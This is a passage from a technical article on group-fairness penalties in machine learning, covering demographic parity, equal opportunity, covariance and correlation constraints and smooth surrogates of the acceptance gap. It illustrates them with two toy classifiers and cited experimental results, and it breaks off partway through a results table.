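# Group-fairness penalties in machine learning and the measures of unfairness they imply

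## Fairness conditions, training penalties and measures of unfairness

Group fairness is the part of machine learning that studies whether automated decisions treat groups of people, such as men and women or younger and older applicants, equally on average. Banks, employers and courts use models that learn from past cases, and such a model can favour one group without anyone intending it. Ordinary training looks for the model with the smallest prediction error. A common remedy is to add a penalty (or regulariser), a quantity that grows as the treatment of the groups diverges, so that training reduces the sum of error and penalty. Researchers often also report the penalty's value on a finished model as a measure of its unfairness. This use needs a separate justification, because researchers design most penalties to be easy for a computer to minimise.

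### Scores, thresholds and two fairness conditions

A classifier sorts cases into classes, here acceptance and rejection. In supervised learning, a developer trains it on examples whose correct answers are already recorded, such as past borrowers labeled by whether they repaid. Most classifiers compute a real-valued score from a person's features and compare it with a threshold to reach a decision. FICO credit scores, the case study in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), work this way. Subtracting the threshold from every score moves the threshold to zero, so we can assume that the classifier accepts anyone whose score is above zero and rejects everyone else.

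Demographic parity is the condition that the classifier accepts every group at the same rate. With f(x) for the score of a person with features x, and A and B for two groups, it is

$$\Pr(f(x) > 0 \mid A) = \Pr(f(x) > 0 \mid B).$$

Hardt and colleagues repeat two objections to demographic parity that Dwork and colleagues had raised. A bank could choose borrowers carefully in group A and choose unqualified ones in group B, and still meet the condition if it approved the same percentage of each group. This can happen without malice when the bank has little data on group B. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect predictor if the groups repay at different rates.

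Their alternative, equal opportunity, is the condition that people who deserve acceptance are equally likely to get it in every group. In lending these are the people who would repay. If y = 1 marks them,

$$\Pr(f(x) > 0 \mid A,\, y = 1) = \Pr(f(x) > 0 \mid B,\, y = 1).$$

A perfect predictor accepts all of them in both groups, so it always passes.

Equal opportunity relies on accurate labels, however, and demographic parity can be defended when the labels are biased. Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn (2022), in *Metrizing Fairness*, construct a case in which the recorded labels are biased against one group but the true outcomes do not depend on group. On the recorded labels, the best classifier that satisfies demographic parity has an error rate of 40%, compared with 35% for the best unconstrained one. On the true outcomes, the rates are 30% and 40% respectively. Neither demographic parity nor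 equal opportunity guarantees that a group benefits. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model a bank whose loans raise or lower borrowers' later credit scores, and show that under either condition the disadvantaged group's average score can rise, stay the same or fall.

### The acceptance gap and two small classifiers

The acceptance gap is the acceptance rate of one group minus that of the other. It is zero exactly when demographic parity holds. Several papers, including *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (Padh, Antognini and colleagues, 2020), call it DDP, short for difference of demographic parity. Papers differ on which group's rate they subtract, so comparisons normally use the absolute value. The gap was also called the "mean difference", and under that name it was the most popular measure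 in early work on the subject, according to *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2015).

As an example, two hypothetical classifiers, P and Q, each score four people in group A and four in group B.

| Classifier | Scores in A | Scores in B | Acceptance rate, A | Acceptance rate, B | Acceptance gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 1, 1, −3 | 3, −1, −1, −1 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
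| Q | 5, 5, −1, −1 | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

P is unfair and Q is fair when judged by acceptance rates. However, Q gives two members of A far higher scores than anyone in B. This doesn't affect who is accepted, but it will affect any measure that uses the scores themselves. The example has no labels yet, so we cannot tell whether P or Q meets equal opportunity. With labels, we could compute the difference in acceptance rates between the groups among the deserving only. Padh and colleagues call this difference DEO.

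### Conditions, measures and penalties

People often use "fairness" for three different things. A condition is a requirement that a classifier either meets or fails. For example, Q meets demographic parity and P does not. A measure is a number for how far a classifier is from meeting the condition, such as P's gap of 1/2. A penalty is a quantity chosen so that a computer can reduce it during training. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) sets out all three: the parity condition, the DDP that measures its violation, and a smooth function that replaces the DDP in optimisation. The penalty has to push a model towards the condition, but its value may not be a sensible measure of how far the model still is from meeting it.

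A fairness condition already separates fair classifiers from unfair ones, but one reason to measure the degree of unfairness as well is that exact equality almost never occurs. With four people in one group and five in the other, a classifier can equalise the acceptance rates only by accepting everybody or nobody. A usable rule must therefore allow some inequality, and setting a limit requires a measure of its size. Statistical tests do not provide this measure because, as Žliobaitė points out, a test can establish that a difference between groups is unlikely to be due to chance without establishing whether it is huge or trivial.

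The more pressing reason to measure degrees of unfairness is that designers have to choose between imperfect models. Several fairness conditions are often impossible to satisfy together, so a designer has to pick the least unfair model from a set in which each one violates some condition. *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (Speicher, Heidari and colleagues, 2018) starts from the problem of deciding which of two unfair algorithms is more unfair. Developers also want to plot accuracy against unfairness, and a yes-or-no condition doesn't give them a scale for doing so.

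The choice can be hard even in a tiny example. Speicher and colleagues describe ten people in three groups and two classifiers. The first classifier accepts two-thirds of the undeserving people in one group and none in the other two, while the second accepts one-third in that same group and all in the other two. Both treat the groups unequally, but the largest difference between any two groups is two-thirds for each classifier, so they tie on that measure. Breaking the tie requires a further idea of what makes one pattern worse.

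Even with only two groups, unfairness can be measured in more than one way. US employment guidelines use a ratio. Under their "four-fifths rule", the less favoured group's acceptance rate should be at least 80% of the other group's. Suppose one employer accepts 10% of group A and 5% of group B, and another accepts 95% of A and 90% of B. The gap in acceptance rates is five percentage points in both cases, but the ratio is 50% for the first employer and about 95% for the second. The gap and the ratio give the same condition for perfect parity but measure departures from it differently. Rychener and colleagues make the same observation about a family of distances between the groups' predictions.

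### Why training cannot use the acceptance gap directly

The acceptance gap is a natural measure of unfairness, but it is hard to use as a training penalty because most modern classifiers learn by gradient descent. The computer calculates how a small change in each of the model's parameters would affect the training objective, then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the objective, and repeats this many times.

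If a small step raises one of group B's −1 scores in P to −0.5, that person is closer to acceptance, but B's acceptance rate is still 1/4 and the gap is still 1/2. The same is true at −0.01. At 0.01 the person has crossed the threshold, so B's rate jumps to 1/2 and the gap drops to 1/4. The gap is therefore flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps, and its derivative is zero wherever it exists. A larger weight does not help, because it only multiplies that zero. A developer who added the raw gap to the objective would get the same gradient steps as one who ignored fairness.

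An acceptance rate is an average of indicator functions, which equal 1 when a statement is true and 0 when it is false. Because these functions jump between the two values, the rate is not differentiable. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, list this as one of the central difficulties of training classifiers to meet targets on their acceptance rates. The difficulty disappears in some special settings, such as Liu and colleagues' model, where a bank directly chooses a probability of lending at each credit score. The bank's acceptance rates therefore change smoothly, and it can penalise the difference between them without modification. A neural network that computes scores does not set these probabilities directly, so the difficulty remains.

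The usual solution is a surrogate, a function that is easy to optimise and replaces the yes-or-no decision. Recent work still relies on surrogates. *Online Augmented Plug-in Inference for Multi-group Fair Prediction* (2026) penalises differences in the groups' mean scores instead of their acceptance rates, and gives the threshold as the reason. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), which concerns models that mark out objects in pictures, penalises the difference in average predicted probability between groups and applies no threshold. The choice of surrogate determines what the penalty measures because, as Padh and colleagues observe, the various relaxations of the gap differ only in what replaces the indicator.

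### Penalties and hard constraints

With a penalty R in hand, the developer trains the classifier f by minimising

$$\text{loss}(f) + \lambda \, R(f),$$

where the loss is the prediction error on the training data and the penalty weight λ sets how much the penalty counts against it. At λ = 0 fairness plays no part. A hard constraint sets a limit instead. The version in *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (2024) is to find the most accurate classifier among those with

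$$|\text{DDP}(f)| \le \delta.$$

With δ = 0.05, a model with a gap of six percentage points is ruled out, however accurate it is. Under a penalty, the same model may well be chosen if its extra accuracy outweighs λ times its penalty.

In a well-behaved problem, the two approaches converge. Liu and colleagues show that as λ goes from zero to infinity, the bank's best policy moves from pure profit-seeking to the policy it would adopt under exact parity. Their problem is convex, which roughly means that it has a single valley, but neural network training is not guaranteed to be convex. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives a toy example of what can go wrong. Let the loss be cos x and the penalty sin x, for x between 0 and π/2. For any λ below 1, the weighted sum is smallest at x = π/2, where the penalty is largest. For any λ above 1, it is smallest at x = 0, where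 the penalty is zero. If a developer wants the lowest loss with sin x at most 0.5, no λ will give that solution.

Ramirez and colleagues also ran a classification test in which the average predicted probability of one class had to reach 70%. They tried twenty fixed weights across six orders of magnitude. The fourteen smallest left the average at 54% or below, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. A method that raises the weight while the average is below 70% and lowers it when the average is above hit the target for fifteen of twenty step sizes on the same grid. Its accuracy at the target was 84%, against 74% for the nearest fixed weight. They concede that a finer search might have found a fixed weight that works. They argue that λ sets the rate at which training trades accuracy for fairness, so the resulting level of fairness is a by-product.

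Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, report a similar problem on real data. On a dataset of law students, increasing the penalty's weight did not always reduce unfairness, while tightening a hard constraint did. The comparison is inexact because their penalty was a squared difference in (smoothed) acceptance rates and their constraint bounded a ratio. Still, the result fits the experience of Cotter and colleagues, who found constraints easier for practitioners because a constraint means the same thing regardless of the model's other objectives.

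Penalties are still common. They fit into standard training software, and they suit cases where fairness is one aim among several and developers have no threshold in mind, as Ramirez and colleagues accept. Some developers also use them to meet a fairness limit. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) includes a comparison method that retrains the model over a grid of λ values and keeps the smallest λ that satisfies the fairness constraint.

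A hard constraint still needs a surrogate, because gradient training cannot follow the raw acceptance gap in either a constraint or a penalty. In practice, the limit therefore often applies to the surrogate. Cotter and colleagues warn that a model trained this way may overshoot the original limit or miss it.

### Turning a penalty into a measure

Any penalty yields a measure of unfairness. Removing the loss and λ from the training objective leaves R(f), and the value of R(f) on a fixed dataset is the penalty-derived measure. It applies to any classifier that produces scores, including one that was not trained with that penalty. For example, P and Q were not produced by training, but every penalty that works on scores assigns each of them a value.

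Fixing the dataset matters because training usually evaluates the penalty on small random batches, and small samples exaggerate unfairness. Suppose a classifier accepts half of each group, so that its true gap is zero, and each batch holds one person from each group. The two decisions differ half the time, which makes the absolute gap in the batch 1, so the average over many batches is 1/2. Rychener and colleagues prove more generally that, for penalties that compare the two groups' distributions of predictions, the average value on a finite sample is at least as large as the true value.

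The recipe also doesn't fix the measure's units. Multiplying the penalty by ten and dividing λ by ten leaves the training problem unchanged but makes the measure ten times larger. Squaring the gap also changes the measure's values. P has a value of 1/2 under the absolute gap and 1/4 under the squared gap. Both give P a higher value than Q, but whether one model is "half as unfair" as another depends on which gap the researcher used.

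Khatti and colleagues train with a smooth stand-in for the yes-or-no decisions, then judge the finished model by putting the actual decisions back into the formula. This gives the squared acceptance gap, which is zero exactly when demographic parity holds. The recipe differs because it keeps the stand-in when measuring unfairness, as does anyone who reports the penalty's own value. Speicher and colleagues object that published trade-offs between accuracy and fairness rely on such model-specific proxies, which makes it impossible to compare models from different training methods. They propose measures derived from axioms instead. How much the stand-in distorts the measurement depends on the penalty. For one of the simplest penalties, the covariance between group membership and score, P and Q are enough to determine the distortion.

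## The covariance between group membership and score

The covariance of two quantities is positive when they tend to rise together, negative when one tends to fall as the other rises, and zero when there is no overall tendency either way. If a classifier's scores are higher on average in group A than in group B, membership of A and score have a positive covariance. In *Fairness Constraints*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015) proposed limiting this covariance during training to bring the groups' acceptance rates closer together. Their method uses group membership only in training, so the finished classifier doesn't need it to make decisions.

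### The constraint and its use as a measure

Let $z_i$ be 1 if person $i$ belongs to group A and 0 if they belong to B, and let $\bar z$ be the average of these values, which is A's share of the dataset. Zafar and colleagues take the covariance between $z$ and a person's signed distance from the decision boundary, the line or surface that separates acceptances from rejections. The distance is positive on the accepting side and negative on the other. For a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, they use that weighted sum as the distance, so it is simply the score $f(x)$. With $N$ people in the dataset, the constraint is

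$$-c \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-\bar z)\,f(x_i) \;\le\; c.$$

They also reverse the problem, minimising the absolute covariance while allowing the prediction loss to rise by at most a chosen percentage. This version reflects the "business necessity" clause in US discrimination law, under which an employer may justify some disparity but must keep it as small as its performance needs permit. A developer can also use the covariance as a penalty, since the constrained problem has an equivalent form in which the covariance acts as a regulariser.

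Zafar and colleagues call the covariance a "novel intuitive measure of decision boundary (un)fairness", and later papers also use it as a measure. *Fair Meta-Learning For Few-Shot Classification* (2020) repeats the definition under the name "decision boundary covariance", and *Understanding Instance-Level Impact of Fairness Constraints* (2022) takes its absolute value as the "empirical fairness measure". In their own experiments, however, Zafar and colleagues judged finished classifiers by the ratio of the groups' acceptance rates, which they called their "true measure of fairness". They wrote that they had observed the link between the covariance and this ratio only empirically. The extended version of the paper (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2019) uses the acceptance gap instead of the ratio.

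### Covariance as a difference in mean scores

The covariance equals the difference between the groups' mean scores, multiplied by a number that depends only on the sizes of the groups. Suppose A has $N_1$ members with mean score $m_A$, and B has $N_0$ members with mean score $m_B$. Since $\bar z = N_1/N$, each member of A has a weight of $1 - N_1/N = N_0/N$ in the sum, and each member of B has a weight of $-N_1/N$. The scores in A add up to $N_1 m_A$ and those in B to $N_0 m_B$, so

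$$\text{Cov} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{N_0}{N}\,N_1 m_A - \frac{N_1}{N}\,N_0 m_B\right) = \frac{N_0 N_1}{N^2}\,(m_A - m_B).$$

If we replace the scores with decisions (1 for acceptance, 0 for rejection), the same calculation gives a covariance of $N_0N_1/N^2$ times the acceptance gap, which is zero exactly when demographic parity holds. This equivalence can fail when the score replaces the decision, a substitution that Padh and colleagues call a linear relaxation.

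The classifiers P and Q show how serious this problem is. In P, the scores are 1, 1, 1 and −3 in A, and 3, −1, −1 and −1 in B. Both means are 0, so the covariance is 0, although P accepts members of A three times as often as members of B. The one heavily rejected member of A cancels the three narrowly accepted ones. In Q, the mean score is 2 in A and 0 in B, and the size factor is $4 \times 4 / 8^2 = 1/4$, so the covariance is 0.5. Choosing the classifier with the smaller covariance would therefore select P, although Q accepts half of each group.

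In a footnote to the 2019 paper, Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that zero covariance does not imply equal acceptance rates, as P illustrates, and say that this is why they call the covariance a proxy. However, in both versions of the paper they also state that equal acceptance rates make the covariance approximately zero in a large enough dataset. Q is a counterexample, and its covariance is still 0.5 with a thousand copies of each person. The statement would be true if scores had the same distribution in both groups, but demographic parity requires only that the same share of each group score above one threshold.

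Equal means do guarantee equal acceptance rates in some cases, for example when the two groups' score distributions can differ only by a shift. One could therefore try to control the shape of the distributions too. *Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines* (2017) describes its basic convex constraint as "fairly weak" and adds a requirement that the scores have a similar spread in each group. In its experiments, the convex approximation of this requirement did not consistently affect fairness. P would satisfy even an exact version, because the scores in B are those in A with the signs reversed, so the two groups have the same mean and variance.

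### Scale, threshold, extreme scores and group size

Multiplying every score by ten multiplies the covariance by ten, so Q would go from 0.5 to 5, but it changes no decision. The scores have no fixed scale, even though they are called "signed distances". The true geometric distance is the weighted sum divided by the length of the weight vector, and dividing by that length would make the measure non-convex. As a result, any limit other than exactly zero, such as c = 0.1, is meaningless until we know the scale of the scores. A classifier can also meet any positive limit by shrinking its scores towards zero. Prediction losses usually discourage this, because they are lower when correct answers have confident scores, but they don't rule it out.

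The measure also ignores the threshold. Let $f(x) = g(x) + b$, where the intercept $b$ is a constant that the classifier adds to everyone's score. Then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (z_i-\bar z)\,(g(x_i)+b) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (z_i-\bar z)\,g(x_i) + \frac{b}{N}\sum_i (z_i-\bar z),$$

and the last sum is zero because deviations from an average always add up to zero. The intercept therefore drops out of the measure, as Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) prove in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*. It does not drop out of the decisions, as a few shifts of P show.

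| Added to every score in P | Acceptance rate, A | Acceptance rate, B | Acceptance gap | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| +2 | 3/4 | 1 | −1/4 | 0 |
| +4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The favoured group changes twice, but the covariance stays the same. During training, prediction error alone determines the intercept, because the fairness term does not depend on it. A bank that tightened its lending after training could create a large gap in acceptance rates between the groups without changing the covariance.

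A few people far from the boundary can dominate the covariance, since each person contributes in proportion to their score. If we move the −3 in P to −1 and the 3 in the other group to 1, no decision changes, but the covariance rises from 0 to 0.25. Those two scores, out of eight, had masked the whole difference between the groups. Yao and colleagues describe several published examples of this weakness, including one from Zafar and colleagues' own 2019 paper. In another, Bendekgey and Sudderth added a single extreme point to a synthetic dataset, and the trained classifier's decision boundary shifted greatly.

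Finally, because of the size factor, the same limit on the covariance allows a larger difference in mean scores when one group is small. The factor is 0.25 for two equal groups but only 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 when one group makes up 10% of the data. A limit of c = 0.05 therefore allows a difference of 0.2 for equal groups and 0.56 when one group makes up 10%. If a group makes up 0.8% of the data, the limit allows a difference of 6.3.

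In one experiment, Zafar and colleagues had a group of that size, the people recorded as "Other" under race in a US census dataset. They set each group's limit as a fraction of the covariance that an unconstrained classifier produced for that group, which cancels the size factor and so removes the leniency. The constrained classifier still did not reach equal acceptance for this group, which they attribute to the difficulty of estimating a covariance from so few people.

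### Versions for equal opportunity and error rates

Dividing by the size factor leaves the plain difference in mean scores. Donini, Oneto and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints*, limit this difference directly, and only among people who deserve acceptance, because their goal is equal opportunity. For a linear classifier with weights $w$, their constraint is

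$$|\langle w,\; u_A - u_B \rangle| \le \epsilon,$$

where $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the average feature vectors of the deserving people in each group. When ε is zero, the weights must be perpendicular to the line that joins the two averages. A developer can achieve this for every linear model at once by transforming the data before training.

They also give a bound on how badly the mean scores can mislead. Write sign f for the decision, as +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. Among deserving people,

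$$|\text{acceptance gap}| \;\le\; \tfrac12\,|m_A - m_B| + \Delta, \qquad \Delta = \tfrac12 \sum_{g \in \{A,B\}} \big|\,\text{mean of } (\operatorname{sign} f - f) \text{ in } g\,\big|.$$

The correction Δ is small when scores are, on average, close to the +1 or −1 that they replace. The inequality also holds for demographic parity if we average over everyone. For P, the difference in means is 0 and Δ is 0.5, so the correction accounts for the entire acceptance gap. For Q, both terms equal 1 and the bound is 2, which is uninformative because an acceptance gap cannot exceed 1.

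Donini and colleagues report that Δ was small in their experiments and that their method beat the best earlier results on four of five datasets. Lohaus and colleagues object that training cannot easily enforce a small Δ, because the condition is not convex. Donini and colleagues check that Δ is small only after training, when one can compute the acceptance gap directly and no longer needs the bound.

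Zafar's group adapted the covariance to a different concern, that a classifier makes mistakes more often in one group. In *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016) label deserving people y = 1 and others y = −1, and replace the score with

$$g(y, x) = \min(0,\; y f(x)).$$

The function g is zero for anyone the classifier gets right and minus their distance from the boundary for anyone it gets wrong. The constraint limits the covariance between g and group membership. Setting g to zero for deserving people aims to equalise only wrongful acceptances (false positives). Setting it to zero for everyone else instead aims to equalise only wrongful rejections (false negatives), which makes equal opportunity the target.

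The 2016 version averaged g over the whole dataset even when only one kind of error mattered, a flaw that Zafar and colleagues corrected in 2019. Suppose g averages −0.2 among the undeserving members of each group, and undeserving people make up half of A but a quarter of B. Over all members, g averages −0.1 in A and −0.05 in B, so the covariance is not zero although the groups fare equally. For false positives, the later version averages g over undeserving people only.

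In one test on 10,000 synthetic people, an unconstrained classifier wrongly accepted 25% of the people who should have been rejected in one group and 6% in the other. The two rates converged as Zafar and colleagues tightened the limit, with some loss of accuracy. Unlike the plain covariance, this version depends on the threshold, because g changes form there. It still weights each error by its distance from the threshold, so one person wrongly rejected with a score of −3 counts as much as three people wrongly rejected with −1. It is also no longer convex, so the solver is not guaranteed to find the best trade-off.

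### Flexible models can satisfy the limit and stay unfair

The plain covariance would be less worrying if classifiers like P were rare in practice. Lohaus and colleagues tested this with 1,000 training points from Adult, a US census dataset used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Their classifiers scored each person by a weighted sum of similarities to a set of reference people, which can produce very flexible decision boundaries. They varied the limit on the linear fairness measure and the strength of an ordinary regulariser that keeps the model simple.

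When the regulariser was weak and the model flexible, the fairness limit did not affect the acceptance gap in the test data. Tightening the limit reduced the gap only when the regulariser was strong, so the regulariser, which was meant to control complexity, was in effect controlling fairness.

Their explanation is that a flexible model can change a few people's scores by a large amount. In a group of 500, lowering one person's score by 50 lowers the group's mean by 0.1 and changes at most one decision. Training minimizes the accuracy lost in satisfying the constraint, and a few extreme scores reduce accuracy less than many changed decisions do. A simple model is less able to change a few people's scores without changing other people's too.

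Lohaus and colleagues then compared methods on six real datasets, with the covariance limit set to zero. Three of the datasets appear below: Adult, a Dutch census dataset with a similar income task, and CelebA, where the task is to predict whether a celebrity in a photograph is smiling. "Flexible" models use a curved (rbf) similarity function, and "linear" models use a straight one. SearchFair is their method, which adjusts the penalty weight until the acceptance gap itself is close to zero.

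| Dataset and model | Training method | Acceptance gap | Difference in mean scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, flexible | No constraint | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Adult, flexible | Zero covariance | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Dutch, flexible | No constraint | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Dutch, flexible | Zero covariance | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Dutch, linear | No constraint | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| Dutch, linear | Zero covariance | 0.03 | 0.03 |
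| CelebA, linear | No constraint | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| CelebA, linear | Zero covariance | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| CelebA, linear | SearchFair | 0.02 | 0.42 |

On Adult, the constraint removed nearly all of the difference in mean scores but almost none of the acceptance gap. Two classifiers on CelebA are a real counterpart to P and Q. One has an acceptance gap of 0.21 and a difference in mean scores of 0.02, while the other has an acceptance gap of 0.02 and a difference in mean scores of 0.42. The penalty-derived measure therefore ranks them in the wrong order. Both classifiers are linear, so flexibility isn't the only cause of the mismatch between the two measures.

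These results are partly due to Lohaus and colleagues choosing the remaining settings for accuracy alone. When they instead discarded settings with poor accuracy and took the fairest of the rest, the covariance constraint did much better and matched SearchFair on most datasets, though it still failed on CelebA with a linear model. They point out that selecting settings this way makes it impossible to tell whether the constraint or the choice of settings produced the fairness.

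### Correlation fixes the scale

The obvious repair for the scale problem is to divide the covariance by the standard deviations of score and group membership, which gives the correlation. Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice*, use its absolute value as a penalty:

$$\left|\frac{\text{Cov}(z, f)}{\sigma_z\,\sigma_f}\right|.$$

Multiplying the scores by ten multiplies both the covariance and $\sigma_f$ by ten, so the correlation doesn't change. Q's correlation is 0.41 at any scale, and P's is still 0 because its covariance is 0. Adding a constant to every score changes neither the covariance nor the standard deviations, so the correlation, like the covariance, doesn't reflect where the scores lie relative to the threshold.

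Using correlation instead of covariance only partly removes the effect of group size. For a given spread of scores, the size factor in the correlation is the square root of the one in the covariance, which makes it 0.5 for equal groups and 0.3 for a 10% minority. The same limit on the correlation therefore allows a difference in means 1.7 times as large with a 10% minority as with equal groups, compared with 2.8 times as large under a limit on the covariance.

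Extreme scores can still distort the correlation. If one person's score grows without limit and everyone else's stays fixed, the correlation between score and membership in two equal-sized groups approaches $1/\sqrt{N-1}$ in absolute value, whatever the other scores are. For 10,000 people this limit is about 0.01, so one sufficiently extreme score can make any classifier look almost perfectly fair.

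The penalty nevertheless worked in a real product. Beutel and colleagues, a team at Google, applied it to a neural network that predicts whether content breaks a product policy, where a false positive means an undeserved sanction. They computed the correlation only on content that did not break the policy. For one group of users, the false-positive rate fell from 1.44 to 1.05 times that of other users. Adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to predict the user's group from the first network's internal values, lowered the ratio to 1.04 but was less stable.

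Beutel and colleagues state that minimising the correlation does not provably minimise their fairness metric. Their model was trained to reproduce human ratings between 0 and 1, so its scores were probably rarely extreme. They judged the model by its false-positive rates at the actual threshold, so their success supports using correlation as a penalty but offers little support for using it as a measure of unfairness.

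### The case for covariance

Covariance is attractive mainly because it is easy to optimise. For a linear classifier, it is a weighted sum of the model's parameters, so adding the constraint to a convex training problem leaves the problem convex. The solver can then find the best trade-off between prediction loss and covariance, which it cannot do when the constraint is on the acceptance gap instead. The constraint adds little computation, since for a linear model it requires only the average features of each group. Developers can also add a separate constraint for each of several groups.

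On data that suits it, the constraint makes the groups' acceptance rates more equal, as intended. In a synthetic test with 4,000 people, Zafar and colleagues drew the features from bell-shaped distributions and trained a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. Without a constraint, the classifier was 87% accurate and accepted 33% of one group and 74% of the other. A moderate limit on the covariance changed the rates to 44% and 62% and reduced accuracy to 82%. A tight limit changed them to 50% and 51% and reduced accuracy to 74%. On Adult and a dataset of bank customers, they also found that lower covariance went with more equal acceptance rates in the training data.

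The Dutch results above also favour the constraint for linear models. It cut the acceptance gap from 0.17 to 0.03 while the error rate rose from 19% to 23%, about the same as for SearchFair. On Adult, the linear version reached a gap of zero, but this is weak evidence that the constraint works, because Lohaus and colleagues found that it did so by giving practically everyone the same answer.

Covariance penalties remain in use. *COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering* (2026) applies one to clustering, where a computer sorts cases into clusters without any labels. It avoids the central error by replacing the score with the cluster assignment, the equivalent of a decision, so the penalty matches the fairness gap exactly. Hard assignments, like other yes-or-no quantities, proved difficult to optimise. Versions that used them often failed to reduce the gap, while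 versions that smoothed the assignments brought it close to zero.

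## Smooth stand-ins for the yes-or-no decision

The covariance uses a person's raw score in place of the decision, so a few extreme scores can outweigh many decisions. Many other penalties pass the score through a curve first. The curve gives low values to rejected people and high values to accepted ones, and in some versions it levels off at both ends. With φ for the curve, the penalty is built on the surrogate gap,

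$$G_\phi = \text{mean of } \phi(f(x)) \text{ in A} \;-\; \text{mean of } \phi(f(x)) \text{ in B}.$$

Training penalises the size of $G_\phi$ or limits it. If φ is a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, $G_\phi$ is the acceptance gap. If φ(t) = t, $G_\phi$ is the difference in mean scores from the previous section.

### The main curves

The table gives the surrogate gap of P and Q under the step and seven possible replacements.

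| Curve | φ(t) | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step (the decision) | 1 if t > 0, otherwise 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Linear | t | 0 | 2 |
| Hinge | max(0, t + 1) | 0.5 | 2 |
| Log-sigmoid | log(1 + eᵗ) | 0 | 1.85 |
| Convex-concave | min(0, t) | 0 | 0 |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) | 0.120 | 0.131 |
| Hyperbolic tangent | tanh(max(0, t)) | 0.322 | 0.119 |
| Clipped line | min(1, max(0, t + ½)) | 0.5 | 0 |

The linear, hinge, log-sigmoid and convex-concave curves are unbounded, so one extreme score can still move a group's average by any amount. The hinge counts each of the three accepted members of A as 2 and the one accepted member of B as 4, and it gives P the right value only because these errors happen to cancel. The convex-concave curve, which Zafar's group used for error rates, is zero for everyone accepted and weights each rejection by its distance from the threshold, so it gives P and Q the same value.

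The last three curves stay between 0 and 1. Padh and colleagues proposed the hyperbolic tangent, with a constant c that multiplies the score and makes the curve steeper. Their curve is flat below the threshold, so the penalty produces no gradient for rejected people during training. It can push accepted people towards rejection, but it can raise a rejected person's score only indirectly, through parameters that also affect accepted people's scores.

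The clipped line has sharp corners. Khatti and colleagues round them off by replacing max(t, 0) with ½(t + √(t² + μ)), where μ is a small positive number, and call the result the smoothed step. When μ is very small, the smoothed step gives almost exactly the true gaps for P and Q, but only because neither classifier gives anyone a score between −½ and ½.

### The steepness of the sigmoid

With the plain sigmoid, the fair classifier Q looks slightly more unfair than the unfair classifier P. The average for Q is 0.631 in A and 0.500 in B, a gap of 0.131, while the average for P is 0.560 in A and 0.440 in B, a gap of 0.120. This happens because the sigmoid turns a score of 5 into 0.99 and a score of 1 into 0.73, although both people are accepted, and only A has members who score 5.

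Multiplying the score t by a number w inside the sigmoid σ makes the curve steeper. Yao and colleagues call σ(wt) the general sigmoid.

| w | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.151 |
| 1 | 0.120 | 0.131 |
| 2 | 0.322 | 0.060 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.000 |

Doubling w corrects the ranking, and at w = 10 both values match the true gaps to three decimal places. A very small w makes the sigmoid nearly straight over the range of the scores, so the measure becomes proportional to the difference in means.

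Doubling every score has the same effect as doubling w, so the sigmoid measure depends on the scale of the scores. The covariance does too, but the sigmoid measure is worse in one respect, because multiplying the scores of both P and Q by the same number can reverse their order under the sigmoid but never under the covariance.

A steeper curve measures the gap more accurately but makes training less effective. At a score of 1, the slope of the sigmoid is 0.197 when w = 1 and 0.00045 when w = 10, about 430 times smaller. Everybody in P and Q is at least 1 away from the threshold, so at w = 10 the penalty matches P's gap almost exactly but provides almost no gradient to reduce it. Padh et al. and Yao et al. both warn of this trade-off.

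### The error in the surrogate gap

Yao and colleagues study the difference between the true gap and the surrogate gap, which they call the "surrogate-fairness gap". Writing 1(f > 0) for the decision, it is

$$\text{true gap} - G_\phi = \text{mean of } [1(f>0)-\phi(f)] \text{ in A} \;-\; \text{mean of } [1(f>0)-\phi(f)] \text{ in B}.$$

With the plain sigmoid, this error is 0.380 for P and −0.131 for Q. Training reduces $G_\phi$ but not necessarily this error, which has no limit when the curve is unbounded. Yao and colleagues looked for extreme scores in classifiers trained on Adult and on COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal defendants used to predict reoffending. In both, more than 5% of people were outliers, nearly all of them on the positive side of the threshold.

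They then used five of the curves to train linear classifiers on these two datasets and on Bank Marketing, where the task is to predict whether a customer will open a deposit account. The groups differ by sex in Adult, age in Bank Marketing and race in COMPAS. Each cell gives the true acceptance gap on test data, then the accuracy.

| Curve | Adult | Bank Marketing | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.182, 83.8% | 0.192, 91.0% | 0.281, 66.6% |
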